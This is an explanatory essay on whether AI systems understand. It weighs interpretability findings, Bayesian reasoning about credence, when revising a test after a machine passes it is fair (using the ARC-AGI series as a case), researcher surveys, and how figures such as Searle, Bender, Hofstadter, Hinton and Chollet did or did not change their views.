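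Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest of these directions at each position. In the most severe version, Claude still classified text about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

The researchers compare these representations with the global workspace, the central store of information that one theory associates with consciousness. The similarity they claim is functional, in that the model can report these concepts, reason with them and use them for different tasks. They do not claim to have reproduced the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They acknowledge that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the concepts it finds.

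Nanda reproduced the core results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. But on some of his prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. For those prompts, "France" and "Paris" might both affect the output through a general idea of Frenchness, with no separate step from country to capital. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and their colleagues call the finding a landmark, but they warn that Claude lacks a body and an enduring memory of events.

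### From representation to understanding

A model-based account requires more than a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on philosophical theories for five conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a representation. It should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and have acquired its role through a process of selection, such as training. They argue that language models satisfy all five, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires.

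The evidence for the five is uneven. For structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which GPT-3 learned from a few examples to name directions in small grids, and could still do so after researchers rotated the grids. This result is impressive, but it is evidence about the model's behaviour. They also cite probes that recovered the locations of cities from Llama 2's internal activity, which shows what the model encodes. Researchers had to intervene on a model's activity, as they did with the Othello network, to show that a model uses what it encodes.

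Internal evidence of this kind can help Ruth judge whether a system understands algebra in a way that more exams could not. After the system passed one exam, her credence that it understands algebra was 0.5625 on the model-based account. Suppose researchers then find a general procedure for algebra inside the system and show by intervention that it produces the answers. Ruth thinks this finding is 20 times as likely if the system has the right model as if it doesn't, so her odds rise from 9:7 to 180:7, a credence of 0.963.

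The finding also bears on the ability-based account, though less directly, because a system with a general procedure is more likely to handle problems it hasn't been given before. If the likelihood ratio there is 2, her figure for that account rises from 0.9 to 0.947. Her figures for history and experience don't change, and neither does her ceiling of 0.7225. Her overall credence rises from 0.551 to 0.690.

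Even a finding that resembles what a theory of consciousness describes does little to show whether a model meets the experience requirement. Somebody who accepts the workspace theory might well think Claude slightly more likely to have experiences, but somebody who thinks consciousness depends on biology would have no reason to. Nanda says the study did not change his view on the question much.

No one has yet found evidence about algebra as strong as Ruth imagines. The most complete causal explanations concern small networks and narrow tasks, such as legal moves in Othello or sums on a clock. Claude is a large commercial model, but the interventions on it mostly change one concept in a short question. These results support the claim that Claude uses a representation of spiders to count legs. To show that it understands spiders, researchers would need many more such results, about what spiders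 eat, how they catch it and what would happen if their webs were not sticky.

### What would count against understanding

On a model-based account, the clearest evidence against understanding would be finding a table like LOOK-UP's inside the model, or a shortcut, such as basing a diagnosis on the hospital's name on the scan.

Unconnected mechanisms for tasks that ought to depend on the same concept would also count against understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues found models that could define a concept but not apply it. If one mechanism produced the definition of a haiku while another, with no access to syllable counts, generated the poems, that would explain the failures and make them much harder to attribute to carelessness. An internal map that represented one street corner as two different places would be a similar fault.

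Failing to find a good mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding one. The first probes for a linear representation of the board failed, and the swap from Spanish to French did not change how Claude continued the passage, although Claude clearly had information about the language. An edit that has no effect may have missed another copy of the same information.

Researchers can allow for this by saying in advance what an edit should do. Suppose a model solves 3x + 2 = 11 by giving x = 3, and they can find where its activity encodes the 11. If the model uses a general procedure, changing the 11 to 14 should change the answer to 4, and changing it to 17 should give 5. But suppose the answer stays at 3 after they edit every copy of the 11 they can find, and changes when they reword the question without altering the equation. Ruth should then lower her figure for the model-based account, however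 many exams the model has passed.

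## When it is fair to change the standard after a machine meets it

A friend who thinks the model understands algebra might accuse Ruth of cheating. She asked it to pass an exam, and when it did, she asked for two more, which it also passed. Now she wants to edit its internal activity and see whether the answers change as they should, and if it passes that test, she will presumably think of another.

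In their *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin and colleagues complain that sceptics in general revise their hypothesis after each success, so that it always predicts failure just beyond what machines have done. They consider this dogma, not science. The habit is known as the "AI effect". Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, noticed in the 1970s that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence, half-jokingly, as whatever machines haven't done yet.

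Each change of standard can look reasonable by itself, which makes the complaint hard to answer one case at a time. If a sceptic would have dropped any standard that a machine met, then the sceptic's opinion never depended on any of them.

Changing the standard after a machine meets it can be defended on the grounds that a test is only a guess about what understanding requires. People choose a test because the people who pass it usually understand the subject. A machine may then pass in a way the designers didn't foresee, which shows that the test left something out. The complaint that sceptics change their standards also tends to treat them as one person. Someone who never thought chess required understanding has not changed their standard if they are unimpressed when a computer wins.

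### Chess and common sense

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

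In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, a year before it won a match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared this to discovering that you can fly without flapping your wings.

Hofstadter changed his standard for a good reason. In 1997, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which no person can do, and it couldn't talk about poetry or anything else. He also admitted that he had been wrong about chess. But anyone who agrees with him that fast search can replace thought must also accept that the poor chess of earlier programs was never good evidence that machines couldn't think, since those programs may only have been too slow. And anyone who discounted Deep Blue because it relied on search should have been more impressed in 2017 by AlphaZero, which taught itself the game and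 beat a leading conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second.

The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge is less tidy. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2011 as a test of common sense and an alternative to Turing's game. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had pointed out that the meaning of "they" in the following sentence depends on the last verb:

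- The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they *feared* violence.
- The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they *advocated* violence.

In the sentence "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," people see at once that "they" refers to the councillors. If "feared" is changed to "advocated," "they" refers to the demonstrators. Levesque wanted questions like this, which a machine couldn't answer by counting which words often occur together, so that it would need to know something about councillors and demonstrations. Random guessing would get about 50%. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58%, but by 2019 language models with extra training on similar questions were getting about 90%.

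Hardly anyone concluded that these models had common sense. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models relied on statistical clues the question-writers had left in by accident. They collected about 44,000 new questions, called WinoGrande, and used a program to remove those that could be answered from such clues. People got 94% of the new questions right, and the best model got 79%. This supports the suspicion that the older scores overstated the models' ability. But 79% is still far above guessing, so the clues probably didn't explain all of the models' success. Four years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5%.

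### Revisions that predict and revisions that only excuse

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that we should judge a series of theories with a common core, which he called a research programme, instead of one theory at a time. When a prediction fails, scientists can always save the core by changing an auxiliary claim, and defenders of the octopus argument can do the same. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes predict something new and at least some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if its changes only accommodate unfavourable results after they appear.

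The proposal that led to Neptune's discovery was progressive, because it predicted where a new planet would be and astronomers found it there. The proposal of Vulcan also made a new prediction, but the prediction failed, so in Lakatos's terms that change was theoretically but not empirically progressive. Lakatos allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, but he thought they should be honest about its record.

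*Summits and Goalposts* (2026), a Substack essay, uses this distinction to separate moving the goalposts from discovering a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until a climber gets there. It argues that a machine that nearly has some human capability can reveal what people had been taking for granted. In a seminar on whether AI companions can be friends, one student who had made friends online without ever meeting them realised that these friendships included an assumption that they would meet if one of them travelled near the other. A chatbot can't do that, and the student had not known that it mattered until chatbots came along.

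The essay concludes that a critic who changes the standard should offer a positive account of what is missing and use that account to make new predictions. This is good advice, but a new prediction is not enough. A sceptic could propose a test that nobody would pass and correctly predict that machines will fail it.

### Four conditions for a fair revision

Consider again the sealed box that holds either LOOK-UP's table or EQUATION's formula. Suppose a tester had announced that a correct answer for two seconds would show that the box contained the formula. The box gives the correct answer, and the tester now wants to ask about 2.5 seconds. This is a change of standard, and it is obviously fair. Four things make it so:

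1. The reason for the change is independent of the verdict. A table would also be right about two seconds, and this is true whatever is in the box.
2. The new standard makes a new prediction, which could turn out wrong. If the box holds a simple table, it will have no answer for 2.5 seconds.
3. People who understand falling objects can meet the new standard. A tester who demanded the distance to nine decimal places, from memory and within a second, would have to say that no physicist understands falling.
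4. The same rule applies to earlier cases. If the two-second question is useless, it was also useless yesterday, when the tester used it to certify another box that he liked.

The student's remark about friendship is a harder case, because it changes what counts as friendship and doesn't predict what a chatbot will do. But it does have consequences for other cases. Two pen-pals who are both too ill to travel could never meet either, and most of us would still call them friends, so the fourth condition counts against the remark as it stands. The student could say that wanting to meet is what matters, but would then need to explain why a chatbot that says it wants to meet doesn't qualify. For a claim about what a concept involves, the second condition should therefore require a new case on which the claim might give the wrong answer.

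Somebody could meet all four conditions and still be wrong about machines. A sceptic who has proposed five fair tests in a row, and seen machines pass all five, has done nothing unfair but should be much less confident about the sixth.

### The ARC-AGI series

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its coloured-grid puzzles were meant to measure intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released replacements in 2025 and 2026. Someone who hadn't kept track of the changes might well suspect that the standard was being moved unfairly.

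Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, explain why they replaced the first version of their test. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries taken together solved 49%, mostly by brute force, trying one combination of simple operations after another. Nearly half the test therefore seemed solvable by a method that needs little of the intelligence the test was supposed to measure. They started work on a new version in late 2021, three years before OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle, so the change wasn't a response to o3's success.

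A later result supports the worry that machines can pass a test by unforeseen routes. The technology company Cognizant reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that a tiny model, trained only on ARC puzzles for about four hours on one chip, solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

The new puzzles combined several rules, and at least two members of the public had solved each one. On these puzzles, o3's score fell from 53% to 3.0%, and the 2020 winning program's fell from 17% to 1.6%. If the new puzzles had been designed only to defeat brute force, o3's score should have fallen less. They were also harder in general, including for people, who took 2.7 minutes on average and got about two-thirds of their attempts right. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, well above the human average.

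ARC-AGI-3, the second replacement, consists of small computer games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and plan how to win. ARC Prize's *Blog* shows that a preview was running in August 2025, months before any machine did well on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a further reason for the change. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions. While solving grids that contained only numbers, Google's Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC uses the same colour code, but nobody had mentioned ARC or the code to Gemini. This is good evidence that Gemini was trained on ARC material, but not that it would have failed otherwise. In the new version, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones.

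A machine's score on each level of a game depends on how many actions it takes:

score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needed and a is the number the machine needed, with a cap so that one lucky level can't dominate. A machine that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at the launch in March 2026, h came from the second-best of ten players. By April ARC Prize had switched to a player nearer the middle, a revision that made the standard easier for machines to meet.

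The best score at release was 0.50%. *Summits and Goalposts* cites similarly low scores, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and treats the series as a good example of progressive revision. But in early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one software setup and 99.9% with another. By 17 November, ARC Prize's list gave a newer model, GPT-6.2, a score of 100% without stating the setup.

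The essay's verdict never depended on the low scores, and most of it still holds. ARC Prize had reasons for changing its test that were unrelated to any verdict about AI, stated in advance what each version would test, and checked that people could do it. It also reported a failed prediction in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had expected machines to need many more actions than people even when the machines won, but with the more helpful setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels.

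But sceptics should be careful about how they use the series. Its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a low score at launch is close to guaranteed and is weak evidence that machines lack anything deep. How long scores stay low is more informative. They stayed low for five years on ARC-AGI-1, about a year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Each time, the rise in scores counted against the view that the new version had found something machines fundamentally lacked.

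Chollet gave the ARC-AGI series a stopping point in December 2024, when he wrote that we would know artificial general intelligence had arrived once nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The tests therefore need not keep changing forever, even though the ARC Prize Foundation's paper calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". After Astra's result, ARC Prize said that it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to make the next. Most people would fail a test of either. If ARC-AGI-4 is such a test, it might be very useful, but a machine's failure would no longer show a gap between the machine and an ordinary person, and the series would have abandoned its rule of using tasks that ordinary people find easy.

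### Two scores on the same day

Astra's two September scores came from the same model weights. ARC Prize's standard software keeps the notes the model writes but discards its private reasoning between moves. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for preserving that reasoning and summarising long conversations.

For the purposes of a claim that "S understands T", then, the test measured two different systems. Astra scored 62.7% with a notebook and no other memory of its thoughts, a result that partly reflects how well it takes notes. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software supplied working memory. With the Adapter and the model's reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

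Whether accepting only the lower score moves the goalposts depends on why ARC Prize originally excluded helpful software from its official results. It did so because people could build knowledge of the games into the software. In one experiment, such software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game like those the software's builders had studied, but left it at 0% on another. This was a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't apply to the Adapter, which isn't designed for these games. The Adapter preserves a model's own reasoning, and people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

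A better reason to prefer 62.7% is that it came from the standard software, which every company's model can use, so it allows fair comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard software. The right figures for measuring progress between models are 62.7% and 7.8%, but the 99.9% counts when the question is whether any system can learn unfamiliar games of this kind as efficiently as people.

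On a model-based account of understanding, the lower score may be the more interesting one. Astra kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned. Its private reasoning disappeared after every move, so it probably relied on these notes to keep track of the game. They are therefore better evidence of a working model of the game than an explanation given afterwards would be.

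### When enthusiasts explain away a failure

Enthusiasts can also change the standard unfairly, usually by calling each failure an artefact of the test. The same four conditions apply to them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an excuse for a low score that deserved to be taken seriously. OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and blamed the standard software for discarding the model's reasoning and deleting its oldest moves. A company has a motive to explain away a poor result, but this explanation implied that the score would rise if the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. OpenAI made those changes, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran the experiment itself, on the easier set of games, but ARC Prize's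 later results for Astra on hidden games showed a similar effect.

The excuse also had a limit, because 38.3% was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. Most of the distance between Sol's 38.3% and a perfect score therefore needed some other explanation. (The 48% is also a useful correction to the claim that humans score 100%. ARC Prize means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can finish them all.)

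Enthusiasts probably break the fourth condition more often than the others. Someone who says a model deserves credit for what it can do with better software has to give rival models the same help. TNW reports that with Nvidia's software, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. If that software contained no strategies for these games, anyone who credits Astra with 99.9% should credit Claude with a similar score. An enthusiast who dismisses a model's failure because the question was badly worded should also check whether any of its successes came from equally bad questions.

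### Committing in advance

The easiest way to show that a later revision isn't an excuse is to have said beforehand what would count. ARC Prize partly did this. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and it repeated this after Astra's result. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet also said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards it. ARC Prize kept to this when it called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but "real progress" is so vague that the commitment would have been hard to break.

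A more useful commitment would be specific. Suppose Joel, who doubted that a model could pick up unfamiliar hints, agrees to a test with Maya. They would have to settle which model to test, what software it runs with, how many attempts it gets, who writes the hints, and how to keep them out of the model's training text. Joel should also say what he will conclude from each result. He might write that he now gives a probability of 0.2 that the model understands such hints, and that this will rise to 0.6 if the model gets at least 45 out of 50 right, fall to 0.1 if it gets fewer than 30, and otherwise stay the same.

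Writing the numbers down exposes a kind of dishonesty that words can hide. Joel's possible later credences have to average out to his present one, so if p is his probability for a high score and q his probability for a low one,

0.6p + 0.1q + 0.2(1 − p − q) = 0.2

which gives q = 4p. He can promise this much only if he thinks a low score four times as likely as a high one. If he privately expects the model to do well, promising such a large rise would be a bluff.

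The commitment can't rule out every later objection, because nobody foresees every route to a right answer, but it can require each objection to come with a new test. If the model gets 48 and Joel suspects a shortcut, he could have a month to write new hints that people pick up but the model would miss if it relied on the shortcut. If the model gets 20 and Maya blames the format, she could have a month to change the format and show that the score goes up. Until one of them does this, the original result stands, and so does the change in credence that Joel promised.

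## Whether the parties have changed their minds

Few people in the real dispute have written down beforehand what would change their minds, as Joel did. To find out who has changed their mind, we have to rely on surveys and on what well-known people said before and after the machines improved.

### Three surveys

In October and November 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, the PhilPapers Survey polled philosophers around the world who publish in English. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* words one question as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" Of the about 1,030 philosophers who gave a view, 67% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% favoured "understands", and the rest gave another answer.

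The philosophers surveyed were judging Searle's imaginary room, not a real machine. A philosopher might think that following a rule book is the wrong kind of process for understanding but that a neural network could have the right kind. Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that many philosophers had not ruled out machine minds. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 82% rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, but that 39% leaned towards consciousness in future systems and 27% leaned against it.

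The survey of language-technology researchers that Mitchell and Krakauer cite took place in May and June 2022. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, "given enough data and computational resources", "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also learned from images or other sensory data. The survey was completed by 480 people, but the published figures cover only the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible.

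Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought their field should. Two researchers who gave opposite answers may therefore have disagreed only about what the word means. Only 36% thought text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language, so roughly 15% or more must have thought that a text-only model could understand language but that no such test could measure it. A record score on a text benchmark should not have changed these people's minds much.

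The third survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), questioned 303 researchers in fields including language technology, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. Asked "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?", 29% said yes. Only 36% ticked language understanding as a feature of intelligence that they thought current systems lacked. Højer and colleagues take the 36% figure as a sign that opinion had changed since the even split of 2022.

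That conclusion is hard to justify. The 2022 statement was about what some model could do in principle, while the 2025 question was about existing systems. Leaving a box unticked is also weaker than saying that a system understands language. On the same list, 47% did not tick embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body, so many people probably left boxes blank for other reasons.

Results from different questions put to different samples do not establish a trend. Even the same question can get different results if different people answer it. In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents in the United States agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of those in Europe. If a sample had equal numbers from these two groups and nobody else, 46% would agree. If four-fifths of the sample came from the United States instead, 55% would agree, a rise of nine points without anybody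 changing their mind.

A field's opinion can change without any individual changing their mind. In the 2025 survey, about 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers called current systems intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. If the students keep their views, the overall percentage will rise as senior researchers retire.

Asking the same people twice is a better way to find out whether they have changed their minds. The PhilPapers Survey repeated 30 questions from 2009, and among philosophers who answered both times, the net change for most answers was under two percentage points. That suggests philosophers rarely change their views, though the net change can also be small because people moved in opposite directions. The Chinese room was not one of the 30 questions. All three surveys also ended by January 2025, so they cannot show how anyone reacted to GPT-6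 Astra.

### People who held their view

In February 2011, a week after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, Searle wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Watson did not understand the questions or its own answers, and did not know that it had won. His reason was the same as in his 1980 argument, that the machine only manipulated symbols by formal rules. Watson's victory gave him no reason to reconsider, since his argument already allowed that a machine could answer perfectly without understanding. He died in September 2025 and seems to have published nothing on systems like ChatGPT.

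Chomsky's position was more vulnerable to evidence about AI capabilities. In 1968 he wrote that computational methods could not produce the structures that underlie language. In March 2023, in a *New York Times* essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he argued that ChatGPT was a statistical engine for matching patterns, that it could learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that it described and predicted without explaining anything.

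The three men also predicted in the essay that such programs might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that other people can't reason with him. Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT reported that it gave the right meaning. This counts against the prediction but does little to answer Chomsky's complaint about explanation, since a system could interpret every English sentence correctly without helping linguists explain why English works as it does. Chomsky had a stroke three months after the essay appeared and has since been absent from the debate, so we can't infer from his silence about later models that he was unimpressed by them.

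On 25 March 2025, Bender publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the team behind *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper about GPT-4, and had since moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. According to *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), an account by the debate's host, the Computer History Museum, Bender still believed, as she and Koller had in 2020, that language models learn only from the form of words and that readers supply the meaning of the models' replies.

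She added that it is an extraordinary claim to say a language model understands, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and the data needed to check it must not be hidden. A claim that seems unlikely at the start does need strong evidence, but a few independent tests can together supply it. Developers can also meet her demand for open data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text it uses to train its OLMo models, so a tester could check whether that text contained a problem's solution.

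It is less clear whether Bender would accept the result, because she also said that getting text out of a system tests only how closely it models its training data. If she meant every possible reply, opening the data would make no difference, and the extraordinary evidence would have to be something other than what a model writes. If she meant only replies that resemble the training text, a model with open data that solved really new problems should change her mind, at least a little.

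Bubeck pointed to the speed of progress, from school mathematics to problems that no person could solve alone. But he agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, and thought people could judge it only by talking with a system and probing how deep it could go. This is good advice if the questions are new and the answers can be checked. Otherwise, people may repeat the mistake that ELIZA's users made. He also suggested that people might ask whether the chatbot had helped them to understand, instead of whether it understood. That is a useful question about a tool, but the answer would not show whether the chatbot itself understands, since a good textbook can help people to understand algebra without understanding it.

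Bubeck described understanding as a continuum and said that the models were both parrot and spark, with the balance shifting. He can therefore adjust his view slightly with each new result. Bender denied that the models understand at all, so she could become much less sure of that in private and still give the same answer in a debate.

### Why a person might not move

Suppose several people deny that any machine understands mathematics, and none of them changes her mind when Astra solves almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4. They may have quite different reasons. A good way to learn those reasons is to ask each person what she would have concluded if Astra had failed.

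Someone with an insulated claim should say that she would have concluded nothing, though she may still be open to other kinds of evidence. In the Harvard Gazette, Cheryl Chen says that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Further success at mathematics would not bear on that, but a robot that had lived among people for ten years might. Even that robot would not have changed Searle's mind if a program controlled it.

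Another person might say that she had expected Astra to succeed, so a failure would have astonished her. If so, she should be able to point to something she said before the result, such as a forecast. Her view may also have changed already, as earlier models improved. Comparing her views just before and just after the announcement would miss that change, so her current view should be compared with the one she held several years earlier.

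Someone who suspects a shortcut should be able to name it and suggest a test on which it would fail. Keyon Vafa, who led the study of taxi routes in Manhattan, does this in the same article. He mentions that language models correctly say how to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and some grass so that the marble balances on top, although the question was presumably not in their training text. Vafa accepts that this suggests a working model of physics. But he has also seen a network give almost perfect directions without a coherent map, so he wants evidence that a model's picture of the world stays consistent, which an engineer could try to provide.

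A person who is merely resisting would probably have welcomed Astra's failure as proof that she was right. But this reaction alone doesn't show that she is resisting, because someone who suspects a shortcut can reasonably give more weight to a failure than to a success. On the earlier figures, models define a concept correctly 98% of the time if they understand it and 90% of the time if they don't. If her credence that a model understands the concept is 0.2, a correct definition should raise it only to about 0.21, while a wrong one should lower it to about 0.05.

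Her reactions to many results are more revealing. Small amounts of evidence add up, and after 20 correct definitions of different concepts her odds that the model generally understands what it defines should have grown by

(0.98 / 0.90)²⁰ ≈ 5.5

which takes her credence from 0.2 to about 0.58. If she is still at 0.2, she needs a reason to think that the 20 results were not independent, for instance that the model could have copied all the definitions from the same dictionary. If she has no such reason, she is resisting.

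One person can have several of these reasons at once. In an August 2026 discussion on Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a reader who had studied philosophy in the 1980s wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had answered the criticisms of Dreyfus or Searle, and called what we have seen so far "statistical sleight of hand". He may be right that no machine has answered Searle's argument, since no performance could. But Dreyfus made predictions, and some of them, such as his doubts about chess, turned out to be wrong. Anyone who groups the two together risks treating Dreyfus's predictions as if, like Searle's argument, machine performance could not refute them.

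Bender was about to publish a book called *The AI Con*, and Bubeck worked for a company that sells language models. Both had something to lose by changing their minds in public, so their motives do not help decide which of them had the better reasons.

### People who moved

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind is probably the most famous. In June 2022 he wrote in the *Economist* about nonsensical questions he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later, in a podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave humans far behind.

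He gave two main reasons. The first was that progress had been much faster than he expected. The second was that he had long thought a mind depends on loops, in which activity feeds back on itself, and he was shocked that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could produce what looked like deep thought. Since his theory had led him to expect otherwise, it was reasonable for this to move him. But it doesn't follow that the models think. He could have concluded instead that their output takes less thought than he had supposed, as he did about chess. The models also aren't entirely without loops, since each token they generate becomes part of their next input.

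Neither piece of evidence helped much to distinguish understanding from shortcuts. The nonsense questions were a poor test in 2022, because users had already found that GPT-3 would reject many such questions if the prompt told it that it could. The speed of progress is good evidence about what machines will soon be able to do, but a system that relied on shortcuts could also improve quickly. Hofstadter himself did not treat every success alike. Within weeks of the interview, he published an essay in the *Atlantic* about a text GPT-4 had written in his voice to explain why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought the text was vague, inaccurate and nothing like him.

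The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make language models possible, changed his mind about how soon machines would become smarter than people, though he is often named as another convert on machine understanding. In 2015 he was already telling the *Guardian* that networks could represent thoughts as lists of numbers, and that computers might have common sense within a decade. When he left Google in spring 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He had come to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains, because they store far more knowledge than any person in far fewer connections, and identical copies can share whatever one of them learns.

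These facts about how networks learn help decide between his old view and his new one. But they are not much evidence that a network understands what it has learned, which Hinton hardly doubted in the first place. On that question he has tended to cite striking examples. He was impressed that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and on *60 Minutes* in October 2023 he described a puzzle he had given GPT-4. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. A puzzle like this is better evidence than a friendly conversation, because it has a right answer that a careless reader would miss. But it is only one puzzle, and viewers did not hear how many others he had tried.

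In the discussion on Leiter Reports, a mathematician who works in AI described a similar change of mind. He wrote that the models had done so much more than he once thought they ever would that he was now reluctant to say there was anything they would never do. He cited new results in his own field, which he is in a good position to judge. But he still doubted that the models were conscious, and did not think his change of mind about their abilities required him to change that view.

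Chollet is the clearest case of someone moved by a discriminating test, since he had designed it himself five years earlier. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models mostly apply patterns they have memorised and cannot adapt to anything really new. He cited their poor results on his grid puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. When OpenAI's o3 scored 76% that December, he called it a genuine breakthrough and said o3 could adapt to tasks it had never met. He also said it was not yet a general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

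Chollet did not give up his view of ordinary language models. He suggested that o3 was doing something different, searching through many possible chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, though he admitted this was speculation. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company's reasoning models were just language models with further training. If that is right, either Chollet had been wrong about what language models could become, or the further training changed the models so much that his old claim no longer applied. Interpretability researchers could help decide between these explanations by testing whether a reasoning model solves new puzzles with mechanisms that its pretrained version lacks.
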